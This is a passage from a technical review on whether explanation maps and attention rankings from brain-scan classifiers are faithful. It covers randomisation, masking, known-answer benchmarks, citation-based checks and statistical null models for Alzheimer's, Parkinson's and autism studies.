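Poolpol and colleagues also tested plain attention. Under attention masking, where lower scores are better, the last layer's weights scored 0.407 and attention rollout 0.413, compared with 0.512 for random order and 0.336 for the best gradient methods. Much of the gap between attention and the gradient methods arises because attention weights are the same whichever diagnosis the researcher asks about. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient maps over all three diagnoses, those methods scored between 0.403 and 0.475, about the same as attention or worse. So attention contained some information about what the model used, but less about why it chose one diagnosis over another. The test set had only 116 scans, and the model was right on 57% of them.

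A different problem is that masking one region at a time can miss information the model uses if other regions also contain it. *AdaptAD* tested this kind of masking on a model that takes each brain as 16 slices. The researchers replaced one slice at a time with the average description of that slice. No single replacement changed the AUC by more than 0.004, but removing all eight coronal slices, which run from ear to ear, lowered it from 0.751 to 0.704. Neighbouring slices contain much of the same information, so the model can lose one and use the rest. Neighbouring brain regions probably behave the same way, so researchers should mask them in groups as well as singly.

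### Randomising the model's weights

Another test replaces the model's learned parameters with random numbers and computes the explanation map again. If the new map looks like the old one, the explanation cannot depend on what the model learned and must come from the scan itself, for example from its bright areas and edges.

*AdaptAD* reports this check on 30 participants. The rank correlation between the maps from the trained and the randomised model was 0.22, where 1 would mean an identical ordering, and the paper concludes that the maps reflect more than image contrast. The result is encouraging but limited, because the check randomised only the 3.5 million parameters trained for the task and left the rest of the 89-million-parameter model as it was after training on ordinary photographs. The maps came from SmoothGrad, a gradient method, so the test does not show whether the model's attention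 weights would pass.

Passing the randomisation test also doesn't guarantee that a map highlights the diseased tissue. In a study of brain tumours, *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, Asare (2026) trained six models to classify MRI slices. Once the deeper layers were randomised, the Grad-CAM maps had correlations of 0.19 or lower with the originals. Asare then compared maps from several methods with tumour outlines drawn by experts. Even in the best case, the brightest point of the map fell inside the tumour in only 25.5% of images.

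A map that misses the tumour in this way may still be faithful, since the model might be using something else. Asare's masking experiments help to check this for three of the models, all vision transformers. Their Grad-CAM maps put 33–42% of the total importance in the outer tenth of the image, which contains the border and background. Blanking out everything except the brain lowered their accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, while blanking out the brain and keeping the background lowered it from about 95% to 26–32%, where guessing gives 25%. The models relied on the brain and hardly used the background, so the maps were wrong despite passing the randomisation test.

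### Retraining with other seeds

Retraining a model from different random starting values shows whether its ranking is stable. Wiegreffe and Pinter did this for text and found that attention was stable across runs on sentences from film reviews but fairly arbitrary for some diabetes records.

A researcher can count how many of the top ten brain regions two trained copies of the model share. Two random selections of ten from 90 regions share 10 × 10 / 90, or about 1.1, on average, so copies that share two or three would be only a little better than chance. Researchers also need to know how closely two trained copies agree to interpret randomisation tests. A correlation of 0.22 with a random model would mean something different if the trained copies correlated at 0.4 rather than 0.9.

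Agreement between models trained with different seeds shows that a ranking is repeatable, but not that it is faithful, because every model could give the same region a high weight without using it for the prediction. If the rankings disagree, the scores may be noisy, or the models may have learned to use different regions, in which case each ranking could be correct for its own model. Masking each model's top regions helps to distinguish these two cases.

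The equal-weights test from 2019 would also suit brain models. The average scores in Zhao and colleagues' HOI-Brain are so close to even that the model may not need its attention weights, although averaging can hide very uneven weights in individuals. Retraining the model with every weight fixed at 1/90 would show whether it needs them. If accuracy held, the ranking would describe weights the model doesn't need.

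### Testing explanations against a known answer

All these tests are indirect, because nobody knows which regions a trained model used. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, avoided this problem by giving models tasks for which the researchers knew where in the scans the relevant information was. They used scans from 45,760 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health research database.

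They first showed why such a test is necessary. They trained a model to predict age from brain scans and applied several explanation methods to its predictions for people with multiple sclerosis and matched healthy volunteers. Two methods indicated that the model relied more on the ventricles in patients than in volunteers, and two others indicated that it relied on them less. The maps alone did not show which methods were right.

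A task such as "predict the volume of the hippocampus" does not by itself have a known answer. Brain measurements are correlated, so a model could estimate the hippocampus from the size of the ventricles, and a map of the ventricles would then be faithful. Siegel and colleagues removed this possibility as follows:

1. They chose a measurement y, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus.
2. They gathered many related measurements from other regions and reduced them to a few components c₁, c₂ and so on, which capture the variation that regions share, for example through head size or ageing.
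3. They predicted y from these components and kept only the part left over, r = y − (b₀ + b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + …).
4. They trained a network to predict r from the whole scan.
5. They erased the target region from the scans. The network's R², the share of variation it could predict, fell to about zero, which confirmed that the signal was in that region.

Any importance outside the region would then be an error by the explanation method. These single-region tasks formed the first of four stages.

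| Stage | What the model predicted | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Single region | A corrected measurement of one region | The outline of that region |
| 2. Artificial disease | Whether a person was high on one corrected measurement and low on another | The outlines of both regions |
| 3. Lesions | The amount of white matter damage visible on the scan | Each person's own lesions, as marked by software |
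| 4. Brain age | Age | 17 markers of ageing from published studies |

The second stage imitates a disease that affects separate parts of the brain, and the third uses real damage whose position differs between people. Siegel and colleagues scored the first three with measures of location. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of a map's total importance that lies inside the correct area:

RMA = Σ (|importance| inside the area) / Σ (|importance| over the whole scan).

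The true positive rate is the percentage of cases in which the correct region was among the three highest-scoring regions. The false positive rate is the percentage in which a method gave high importance to unrelated regions.

Grad-CAM's maps were diffuse and often failed to put the correct region in the top three, even for simple tasks such as predicting the thickness of part of the insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network by fixed rules. With its standard rules, it marked large areas on both sides of the brain when the correct region was one small structure. SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the scan many times and averages the resulting gradients of the output, did best. It located regions accurately, with few false positives, and had the best results on lesions, although its maps of individual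 people's lesions were less sharp.

The failures seem to depend on the kind of image. On ordinary photographs, Grad-CAM and LRP scored well and SmoothGrad scored worse. Siegel and colleagues suggest that the standard LRP rules shift importance toward strong contrasts, such as the edge between fluid and tissue around the ventricles. The simplest LRP rule, which multiplies each input by its gradient, did well on brain images, so the problem is probably the rules tuned for photographs.

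The study has important limits. It used only structural scans and did not test transformers, although the researchers repeated the work on a second architecture besides the main convolutional network. Some networks predicted their targets weakly, with an R² as low as 0.27. In the second stage about three quarters of the people were controls, so a model that always answered "control" would be right about 75% of the time, while the networks were right 80–83% of the time. The fourth stage only checks plausibility, because nobody knows which brain regions a model should use to predict age. In the first two stages the researchers deliberately removed the misleading correlations that occur in real data, so a method that passes can still highlight a scanner artefact when the model relies on one.

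For work on brain classifiers, the results count most directly against heatmaps such as the one from Slimi and colleagues. The study does not show whether attention weights would pass or fail. But it undermines any assumption that attention must work on brain scans because it worked on text or photographs, since moving to brain scans reversed the order of the other methods. The breast MRI study also illustrates the risk of generalising, because Grad-CAM was among the most faithful methods there, but on a different organ, with a different kind of network and a test that measured confidence instead of location.

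### Attribution maps that follow bright edges

The importance LRP gave to strong contrasts may be part of a wider problem. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the answer. In the second it appeared on half of each, and the third had none. The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut, as their AUC was 0.92 on similar photographs but 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was uninformative.

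An attribution method that shows what a model learned should give the watermark high importance for the first group and much less for the others. Clark and colleagues tested five such methods, including two versions of LRP, by dividing the average importance in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio. The network's training, which determined whether the watermark was useful for classification, explained at most 3%. The methods highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without watermarked images, and the maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detecting filter, which uses no model.

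The study used photographs and convolutional networks, and it did not include SmoothGrad or attention weights. If the effect also holds for brain scans, it would distort the anatomical check, because the ventricles have some of the strongest edges in a structural scan and also enlarge in Alzheimer's disease. A map that only followed edges would therefore agree with known anatomy. AdaptAD's maps favoured the ventricles in healthy people as well as in patients, which is a reason for caution.

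This result is compatible with the low correlation in AdaptAD's randomisation test. That test compares a trained model with a partly random one, whereas Clark and colleagues compared trained networks with each other. Training on almost any images teaches a network to respond to edges, so a map can change a great deal when the weights become random and still show little about which features this particular model uses. A stricter test for brain data would compare a model trained on real diagnoses with one trained on the same scans for an unrelated task.

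### Known answers for attention on brain data

No study seems to have planted a known signal in brain scans yet and checked whether attention weights highlight it. The closest studies each lack part of this design.

Some studies compare a model's highest-ranked regions with the known functions of the brain. *BrainMAP* (2024) reports such a test on scans of people performing movement tasks. Experts listed the regions that should be active, and the researchers checked how many of them were among the ten and thirty highest-scoring regions. The scores came from separate explanation methods, not from attention. In *Machine Learning on Dynamic Functional Connectivity* (2024), the researchers trained a simple classifier on each deep model's features and took the 40 regions with the highest weights. Among the models that process a scan as a sequence, the transformer's list contained more movement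 regions and a convolutional network's list more language regions. Both tests compare the regions with well-established knowledge of the brain, which most disease studies lack. But a model can recognise a movement task without using every movement region, so the tests still measure whether the regions are plausible, not whether the model used them.

*Individualized lesion-symptom mapping using explainable artificial intelligence* did plant a signal, by simulating cognitive scores from damage in three chosen regions. As one region's contribution was raised to two and then four times that of the others, its importance rose in the maps from all three types of model tested, none of which used attention.

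The missing experiment would be straightforward to run with existing data and methods. A researcher could train a transformer that reads atlas regions to predict one of the corrected measurements from Siegel and colleagues, then check whether the correct region comes first in the column means. Repeating this for many regions and several seeds would show how often the ranking can be trusted and whether it fails more often for small regions.

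A ranking that perfectly reflected what the model used could still disagree with known anatomy. *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* compared explanation methods on functional MRI, using models that identified what a person was doing or perceiving. The methods that captured the model's decisions most faithfully agreed less well with other evidence about which brain areas are involved. The researchers' explanation is that a mental state often involves a large cluster of neighbouring points with similar signals, and a model can identify the state from only some of them. A faithful map leaves out the rest, however active they were.

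## Comparing the ranking with published findings

Most teams check a ranking against the medical literature by hand. They take the ten highest-scoring regions, find an earlier paper linking each one to the disease, and report that the list is consistent with previous research. Alzheimer's researchers worked in a similar way before attention-based models were common. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2019) reports that most earlier groups judged their heatmaps by eye. They noted that their networks focused on areas such as the hippocampus, amygdala and ventricles, and occasionally the thalamus or parietal lobe, but did not measure the pattern against an atlas.

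Matching the ranked regions to published findings by citation is quick, and it can catch a ranking that makes no medical sense. But a researcher who needs support for a region looks for papers that found a change there, and has no reason to count the papers that examined the region and found no change.

### A citation for every region

Zhao and colleagues follow this practice in discussing HOI-Brain, their transformer that ranks 90 brain regions by attention. For Alzheimer's disease, they cite a review of resting-state MRI studies to support the ranking of the hippocampus and neighbouring regions. For the caudate nucleus, a deep structure involved in movement and habit, they cite a study of altered caudate connectivity. Both sources suit a model that uses functional connectivity.

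Zhao and colleagues offer weaker support for Heschl's gyrus, where sound first reaches the cortex. They cited a study of connectivity between the auditory and reward systems, but it used ADNI scans, and HOI-Brain was also trained on ADNI. They also cited research that identifies hearing impairment as a risk factor for dementia. That finding concerns whole populations and does not predict unusual connectivity in Heschl's gyrus. If symptoms and risk factors count as support, very few regions would fail a comparison with published findings. They do recommend testing the sensory regions in independent groups.

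The Parkinson's list from Zhao and colleagues shows that citations can appear to support the wrong region. Its top entry is PCG.R, node 36 in their full table, which is the right posterior cingulate gyrus in the AAL atlas, on the inner surface of the brain toward the back. They discuss it as a sensorimotor region and cite studies of disrupted sensorimotor networks, so they probably misread the abbreviation. The atlas's main motor region is the precentral gyrus, labelled PreCG, which the model ranked near the bottom, 73rd on the right and 85th on the left.

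A paper can also present the same region as both a match with earlier findings and a new discovery. Xu and colleagues' model ContrastPool, which contrasts summary networks of different groups, highlighted parietal and "posterior" areas for Alzheimer's disease, and they report that this matches earlier research. In the next paragraph, they list the "posterior" area among regions that diverge from conventional understanding and say that the existing literature had not identified it. The name "posterior" is vague and probably comes from an atlas label for the rear part of the dorsal attention network, which helps direct attention to places in space.

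Researchers can find published support for opposite results. Zhao and colleagues measured how strongly groups of four regions rise and fall together. This coordination was weaker in people with Alzheimer's disease than in healthy volunteers, but stronger in diagnosed than in prodromal Parkinson's disease, and stronger in autistic than in non-autistic people. They cited earlier work to explain the weaker coordination in Alzheimer's disease, hallucinations to explain the increase in Parkinson's disease, and excessive connectivity in autistic children to explain the increase in autism. Each explanation may be correct, but they chose it after seeing the direction of the result, so the agreement is weak evidence.

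### Two models, the same three diseases

ContrastPool and HOI-Brain both learned from resting-state functional MRI in ADNI, PPMI and ABIDE, so their findings can be compared. ContrastPool scores connections between regions, and Xu and colleagues named the areas at the ends of the connections with the most attention. The HOI-Brain column below follows the full published ranking, which puts the right temporal pole sixth for Alzheimer's disease, although the paper's discussion names the left.

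| Disease | Areas highlighted by ContrastPool | Top ten regions in HOI-Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | Parietal, "posterior" | Both caudate nuclei, left hippocampus, both parahippocampal gyri, left amygdala, both olfactory cortices, right middle temporal pole, right Heschl's gyrus |
| Parkinson's disease | Temporal, ventral prefrontal | Right posterior cingulate, left medial orbitofrontal cortex, right inferior and superior parietal cortex, left amygdala, three parts of the right inferior frontal gyrus, right thalamus, right superior temporal gyrus |
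| Autism | Prefrontal, parietal, cingulate | Both inferior temporal gyri, both middle temporal poles, both caudate nuclei, left supramarginal gyrus, left inferior frontal gyrus, right anterior cingulate, right rolandic operculum |

Both teams report that their findings agree with the literature on all three diseases, but the two sets of findings agree much less with each other. For Alzheimer's disease, HOI-Brain's top ten contains no parietal region, and the highest-ranked one, the left precuneus, is 22nd in its full ranking.

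The other two rows look more alike, because the supramarginal gyrus is parietal, the inferior frontal gyrus is prefrontal and the orbitofrontal cortex is ventral prefrontal. But ContrastPool's areas are broad. By a rough count, 36 of the 90 AAL regions are prefrontal, parietal or cingulate, so ten regions picked at random would include four of them on average. HOI-Brain's autism list has three. For Parkinson's disease, about 22 regions are temporal or ventral prefrontal, so ten random regions would include 2.4 of them on average, and HOI-Brain's list has three. On these broad areas, the two models agree about as often as chance would predict.

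Another autism ranking can be compared more closely with HOI-Brain's because it uses the same 90 regions. *BLEG* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a graph neural network with help from a language model that writes descriptions of each brain network. It ranks regions by the average of the graph neural network's internal representations, not by attention. Its top ten regions for ABIDE include the precuneus and amygdala on both sides, the inferior parietal cortex, medial orbitofrontal cortex, Heschl's gyrus, anterior cingulate and parahippocampal gyrus. It also cites earlier studies in support of these regions.

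Only one of the regions named in the published findings, the anterior cingulate, is also in HOI-Brain's top ten. Two random lists would overlap about as much. HOI-Brain ranks the two sides of the precuneus 33rd and 80th, and the two sides of the medial orbitofrontal cortex 76th and 81st.

### Could both lists be right?

A defender of these models can reply that they answered different questions, so their lists should differ.

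The two studies used different groups. For Alzheimer's disease, Xu and colleagues compared people with normal cognition or only memory concerns to people with late mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. Of the 167 people in the more impaired group, 102 had late mild cognitive impairment, so the areas reported for Alzheimer's disease mostly reflect an earlier stage. HOI-Brain's data had 90 people with Alzheimer's disease, 76 with mild cognitive impairment and 96 healthy volunteers.

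The atlases also differed. Xu and colleagues used the cortex-only Schaefer atlas for ContrastPool, so its list could not have included four of HOI-Brain's top ten Alzheimer's regions: both caudate nuclei, the left hippocampus and the left amygdala.

Finally, the models use different features. ContrastPool uses correlations between pairs of regions, whereas HOI-Brain gave more than half of its weight, on average, to groups of four regions.

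This defence is reasonable, and the disagreement alone does not show that either model is wrong. However, the same argument weakens the check against the literature, because published studies also differ in their participants, atlases and measurements. A researcher could use these differences to excuse any mismatch between a model and earlier findings. A direct test would train both models on the same people, with the same atlas and diagnostic groups, and then compare their rankings.

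Such a test would not remove every difference, because even a single model can give two maps. Han, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Functional Brain Connectome Analysis*, combined a linear model and a graph attention network as two pathways of one model. They examined it on data from more than 7,000 people, using 360 brain regions to predict fluid intelligence scores. The attention map emphasised connections within established brain systems, while the linear weights were spread more evenly. Han and colleagues describe the patterns as complementary and say that they align well with established neuroscience. That may be true, but if a team published only one map, the connections it reported as important would depend on which map it chose.

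Zhao and colleagues compared HOI-Brain's Parkinson's list with studies of what characterises Parkinson's disease in general. But the model separated diagnosed from prodromal cases, so studies comparing patients with healthy volunteers are the wrong reference, whether or not the list matches their findings.

### What weak accuracy means for a ranking

Even a model that guesses at random produces a ranking, so a ranking shows something about a disease only if the model can detect that disease. Both teams report their models' accuracy alongside that of simple methods that do not use attention, which lets readers judge how much the models learned. The last column shows the accuracy of always predicting the largest group.

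| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Best simple method | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | ContrastPool | 67.1% | 62.6% (nearest neighbours) | 61.8% |
| ADNI | HOI-Brain | 75.9% | 71.1% (support vector machine) | 36.6% |
| PPMI | ContrastPool | 64.0% | 63.7% (support vector machine) | 54.1% |
| PPMI | HOI-Brain | 66.1% | 64.2% (support vector machine) | 50.0% |
| ABIDE | ContrastPool | 68.6% | 65.8% (logistic regression) | 54.0% |
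| ABIDE | HOI-Brain | 65.6% | 63.1% (logistic regression) | 52.4% |

The ADNI rows are not comparable with each other, because ContrastPool sorted people into six groups and HOI-Brain into three.

On PPMI, HOI-Brain's lead over the support vector machine, a standard classifier from before deep learning, is about two people out of 106. ContrastPool's lead is less than one person out of 209. On ABIDE, ContrastPool leads logistic regression by about three percentage points. Logistic regression multiplies each connection by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Xu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference on ABIDE between ContrastPool and the best of the other specialised brain-network models (p = 0.008).

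In Xu and colleagues' results, ContrastPool beat a plain graph convolutional network by 7.7 points on ABIDE. Dong and colleagues found a gap of only 0.8 points on a 618-person selection from ABIDE, with accuracies of 69.9% for ContrastPool and 69.1% for the plain network. GraphSAGE, another general-purpose graph model, reached 70.7%. Dong and colleagues were promoting their own model and had no particular reason to favour any of these three. The smaller selection and different atlas may explain part of the drop in ContrastPool's advantage.

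Han and colleagues tested many models on ABIDE and three other datasets and found that logistic regression and other simple methods often matched or beat graph deep learning. *On the Limits of Applying Graph Transformers for Brain Connectome Classification* (2025) reports that attention-based models, including the graph transformer Exphormer, did not improve the classification of brain networks.

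Han and colleagues also found a likely reason. On ABIDE, 200 numbers describe each region, but they vary in only about 26 independent ways, so regions already look alike before the model mixes their information. When the researchers let regions exchange more information, the descriptions grew more similar and the predictions got worse, though models with skip connections kept their accuracy. Similar descriptions also make a ranking less reliable, because attention can shift between regions with little effect on the diagnosis.

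A model that classifies two in three people correctly may have detected a real but small effect, so weak accuracy does not prove that its ranking is wrong. However, HOI-Brain misclassified roughly 350 of the 1,025 people in ABIDE, and the published region scores are averages over everyone, including those it misclassified. Many different small effects could also produce the same accuracy, so the ranking may describe only one of several possible solutions.

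A researcher can also rank the regions with logistic regression, adding up the absolute weights of each region's connections, to check the attention ranking. If this simpler ranking matches the published literature as well as the attention ranking does, the attention ranking's agreement with the literature is not evidence that attention found anything logistic regression did not.

### Scoring against a fixed reference map

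The alternative to matching by citation is to choose the reference map first, then count how many top-ranked regions appear in it. Let N be the number of regions in the atlas, K the number in the reference map, k the number of top-ranked regions examined, and h the number of hits (examined regions that are also in the map).

The simplest score is top-k overlap, h / k, the share of the list that the map contains. It does not show how much of the map the model missed, which requires h / K. The Dice coefficient combines the two:

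Dice = 2h / (k + K).

It runs from 0 for no shared regions to 1 for identical sets. Enrichment divides the number of hits by the number expected from a random list:

enrichment = h / (kK / N).

Suppose the atlas has 90 regions, the disease map contains 18 of them, and the researcher examines the model's top ten. Ten regions chosen at random would include 10 × 18 / 90 = 2 from the map on average. If four of the model's ten are in the map, the overlap is 40% of the list and 22% of the map, the Dice coefficient is 8 / 28 = 0.29, and the enrichment over chance is 4 / 2 = 2. The Dice coefficient is hard to interpret without its maximum and its chance value. Here the maximum is 20 / 28 = 0.71, because ten regions cannot cover 18, and the chance value is 4 / 28 = 0.14.

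The next step is to calculate how often a random list would do as well. The chance of exactly h hits is

P(h) = C(K, h) × C(N − K, k − h) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the same calculation as drawing ten cards from a deck of 90 in which 18 are marked. The table compares that map with one that contains half the atlas.

| Hits in the top ten | Chance of at least this many, 18-region map | Chance of at least this many, 45-region map |
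|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 99% |
| 3 | 32% | 96% |
| 4 | 11% | 84% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 63% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 37% |
| 8 | below 0.01% | 4.5% |

A random list of ten regions gets at least four hits about 11% of the time, so a paper's statement that "four of the ten regions are known to be affected" is weaker evidence than it sounds. Five hits are much better evidence if the map has 18 regions. If the map has 45 regions, a random list averages five hits, so five hits are no evidence of a match, and the researcher would need eight.

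Citation matching is a weak test because its unstated reference map contains every region for which a researcher could find a supporting paper. For a much-studied disease, that may be most of the brain. If the map includes all 90 regions, any ten regions the classifier ranks highest will match.

A researcher who tries the top five, ten, 15 and 20 regions and reports only the best result has four chances to succeed. One way to avoid choosing a cut-off is to calculate an AUC for the whole ranking. This is the share of pairs, one region from the map and one from outside it, in which the map region ranks higher. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

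HOI-Brain's Alzheimer's ranking does well on these measures. A minimal map of the disease has six regions, the hippocampus, parahippocampal gyrus and amygdala on both sides. Four of them are in the ranking's top ten. A random list would have 0.67 on average, and the chance of it having four or more is about 0.1%. Across the full ranking, the six regions come 2nd, 3rd, 4th, 8th, 24th and 28th. When each map region is paired with each region outside the map, the map region ranks higher in 456 of the 504 pairs, an AUC of 0.90. Nobody fixed this map before the ranking was public, so the figures illustrate the method and are not a fair test, but they are much more informative than a list of citations.

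If the reference provides a size of effect for every region, researchers can also compare two complete rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (N(N² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of region i. A value of 1 means identical order, and 0 means no overall relation. Attention scores have no sign, so the reference should rank regions by the size of the change and ignore its direction. The measure gives the middle of the ranking as much say as the top. In a list as flat as HOI-Brain's, noise in the middle can hide agreement at the top.

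### Null models for a brain that is smooth and symmetric

The calculation with marked cards assumes that each region lands in the top ten independently of the others, which isn't true of brain regions. Neighbouring regions have similar signals, partly because of the biology and partly because scanning and preprocessing blur the image. The left and right halves of a structure also have similar signals. A model that ranks one region highly will therefore tend to rank its neighbours and its mirror image highly too, so hits will cluster.

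HOI-Brain's ten Alzheimer's regions belong to seven of the 45 left-right pairs. All three pairs in the small medial temporal map (hippocampus, parahippocampal gyrus and amygdala) are among those seven. If pairs were independent, this would happen by chance about 0.25% of the time. But these three are neighbours, and if they always rose and fell together, the chance would be about 7 in 45, or 16%. The true chance lies somewhere between these figures, and counting regions cannot show where.

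A null model is a way to generate rankings that have no real relation to the disease but otherwise resemble the real one. For the cortex, researchers often use a spin test:

1. They inflate the folded surface of each half of the brain into a sphere, with the region scores attached.
2. They rotate one sphere by a random angle and apply the mirror-image rotation to the other, which keeps neighbours together and preserves left-right symmetry.
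3. They give each region the score that has landed on it and count the hits again.
4. They repeat this thousands of times and calculate p = (1 + b) / (1 + R), where R is the number of rotations and b is the number that produced at least as many hits as the real ranking.

The test fails for structures below the cortex because they do not lie on its surface. These include the hippocampus, amygdala and caudate, which are among the regions that matter most. Researchers can instead generate random three-dimensional maps that are as smooth as the real map, and make them symmetric when the real map is. Shuffling deep structures only among themselves is simpler, but an atlas may have so few of them that this method has little statistical power.

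These null models account for the shape of the map but not for biases in the classifier. A transformer may give more attention to regions with clean signals whatever the diagnosis, and some of those regions could be in the reference map. To check for this, researchers can retrain the model many times on shuffled diagnostic labels and score each new ranking against the map. If the models trained on shuffled labels match the map as well as the real one does, the agreement does not come from the disease. The test takes a lot of computing, but it is usually feasible because most brain-network datasets are small. It matters most for models with weak accuracy.

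### Building the reference map

In *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2025) measured how much heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and guided Grad-CAM overlapped with a reference map from a large meta-analysis. They call the reference a "ground truth map", but it is ground truth only about the disease, so a high overlap shows that a heatmap is plausible without showing that it is faithful to the model.

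A coordinate-based meta-analysis combines the locations that earlier studies reported. Most scan studies publish the coordinates of their strongest group differences in a standard space. In a common version, activation likelihood estimation, software puts a three-dimensional blur around each coordinate, narrower for larger studies. This gives a map for each study i, in which Mᵢ is the estimated probability that a real effect lies at a given point. The software combines the maps as

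1 − Πᵢ (1 − Mᵢ).

For example, if three studies have values of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01 at one point, their combined value is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 0.059. The software then compares each combined value with those expected if the same coordinates were scattered at random through the grey matter. The map shows the points whose values are unusually high by this comparison.

A coordinate-based meta-analysis depends on what researchers chose to publish. Studies that found no difference contribute no coordinates. Studies that examined only the hippocampus cannot report findings elsewhere, so including them would make the hippocampus look more consistently affected than it is. A careful meta-analysis uses only studies that searched the whole brain.

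Large research consortia avoid some of these problems. In projects such as ENIGMA, many laboratories process their scans in the same way and pool the results for every region, including those without a difference. The usual measure is an effect size,

d = (mean in patients − mean in healthy volunteers) / standard deviation.

The consortium averages the effect size d across sites, giving more weight to more precise estimates. A full list of effect sizes makes rank correlation possible. It also shows which regions the disease leaves mostly unchanged, which can't be learned from a collection of positive findings. However, much of this work measures the volume or thickness of brain structures, so it is a poor reference for models that use functional connectivity data.

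The published findings used to check a ranking must match its scan type and the groups studied. Checking HOI-Brain's Parkinson's ranking requires resting-state studies that compare prodromal with diagnosed people. Checking ContrastPool's Alzheimer's areas requires resting-state studies of people with late mild cognitive impairment as well as people with Alzheimer's disease. If no such studies exist, researchers should report that the ranking cannot be checked yet instead of using the nearest available map.

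The map also has to use the model's atlas. A meta-analysis produces clusters of points, so researchers need a rule for when a cluster counts as covering a region, for example when it fills at least a fifth of the region's volume. A very loose rule can turn a precise map into one that covers half the brain, and the table of chance hits shows the consequences. Researchers should also drop any region the atlas lacks.

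Overlap between the people in the reference studies and those in the training data is harder to avoid, because many studies use the same public collections. Researchers can leave out studies that used the collection the model was trained on, or recalculate the map without them and see whether the score changes. They can also build two maps from separate halves of the literature and measure how well the maps agree. If the Dice coefficient between the two maps is 0.5, a model that scores 0.45 is close to the best score that can be expected.

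All these choices affect the score, so before researchers examine the model, they should write down the region list, the number of top regions, the measure and the null model, ideally in a dated public registry. They should also name regions they expect to score low, so that a high score there counts against the model. It helps if the person who builds the map has not seen the ranking.

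## Alzheimer's disease: a well-established map and measured agreement

Of the three conditions, Alzheimer's disease offers the best chance of a fair check. Researchers have studied its effects on the brain for decades, using tissue samples and scans. Several teams have measured how closely a model's highlighted regions match a reference map, instead of citing a paper for each region.

### Where the disease damages the brain

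Typical Alzheimer's disease starts in the medial temporal lobe. Tangles of tau protein appear first in and around the entorhinal cortex and in the hippocampus, and later in the rest of the cortex. Tissue loss follows a similar course. Ledig, Schuh and colleagues (2018) measured this loss in *Structural brain imaging in Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment*. They used software to divide 5,074 ADNI scans into 138 regions and corrected the volumes for age, sex and head size.

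The table gives some of their results. The first two columns of figures compare 322 patients with 404 healthy volunteers. The last column compares 177 people whose mild cognitive impairment later progressed to Alzheimer's disease with 166 whose impairment stayed stable.

| Structure | Volume in patients against healthy people | Effect size, patients against healthy | Effect size, progressing against stable impairment |
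|---|---|---|---|
| Amygdala | −20% | 1.56 | 0.72 |
| Hippocampus | −17% | 1.52 | 0.55 |
| Entorhinal cortex | −19% | 1.51 | 0.65 |
| Temporal horns of the ventricles | +66% | 1.27 | 0.67 |
| Inferior temporal gyrus | −11% | 1.17 | 0.51 or less |
| All ventricles | +46% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| All cortical grey matter | −5% | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| White matter | +2% | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The temporal horn is the part of each lateral ventricle that runs alongside the hippocampus. If hippocampal volumes in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, an effect size of 1.52 means that a randomly chosen patient has a smaller hippocampus than a randomly chosen healthy person about 86% of the time. A support vector machine given only the regional volumes separated patients from healthy people with a balanced accuracy of 89%, so a deep network can score well on this task without finding anything new.

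The order of regions within the medial temporal lobe is less certain than the table suggests. *Baseline MRI Predictors of Conversion from MCI to Probable AD* also compared progressing with stable impairment in ADNI data, but reported the largest effect in the hippocampus (0.60) and ranked the amygdala fifth (0.48), behind parts of the temporal cortex. Results for the entorhinal cortex vary too. In *FastSurfer-Based Brain Morphometry and Machine-Learning Classification Across the Alzheimer's Disease Spectrum*, a small difference in its thickness on the left side was no longer significant after adjustment for age, sex and education, while the differences in the hippocampus, amygdala and ventricles remained. A fair check should therefore accept any order among these medial temporal regions.

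The regions where FDG-PET shows the largest drop in glucose use are not the ones that shrink the most. The drop is usually clearest in the posterior cingulate cortex and the precuneus, which lie on the inner surface of the brain toward the back, and in the temporoparietal cortex, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet.

In Alzheimer's disease, resting-state functional MRI usually shows weaker connectivity between regions of the default mode network, especially at the back of the brain. The regions in this network are more active at rest than during a demanding task. They include the posterior cingulate, the precuneus, the angular gyrus in the parietal lobe and the medial prefrontal cortex, and the network is closely linked to the hippocampus. Connectivity findings vary more between studies than atrophy findings do.

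These differences affect the score of HOI-Brain, the functional MRI model from Zhao and colleagues. Its ranking matched a six-region medial temporal map very well, but that map comes mainly from research on atrophy. A map of connectivity changes would also include the precuneus and angular gyrus, and HOI-Brain ranked no parietal region higher than 22nd.

### How the pattern changes with stage

Ledig and colleagues found that the hippocampus shrinks by about 1.1% a year in healthy older people, 1.7% in people with stable mild cognitive impairment, 4.1% in people whose impairment progresses and 4.8% in Alzheimer's patients. The entorhinal cortex shrinks by 4.0% a year in people whose impairment progresses and 3.7% in Alzheimer's patients, so its fastest shrinkage may come before dementia.

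Nerve cell counts show the same early start. *Early neurone loss in Alzheimer's disease* reports that cell loss in one layer of the entorhinal cortex had an effect size of 0.25 before symptoms, 1.06 in mild cognitive impairment and 3.28 in moderate Alzheimer's disease. Losses in the nucleus basalis, a small cell group at the base of the brain that sends signals to the cortex, were about as large in the early stages and larger in moderate disease. Common atlases leave this structure out, so even for Alzheimer's disease the reference map includes damage in a region that most classifiers have no label for.

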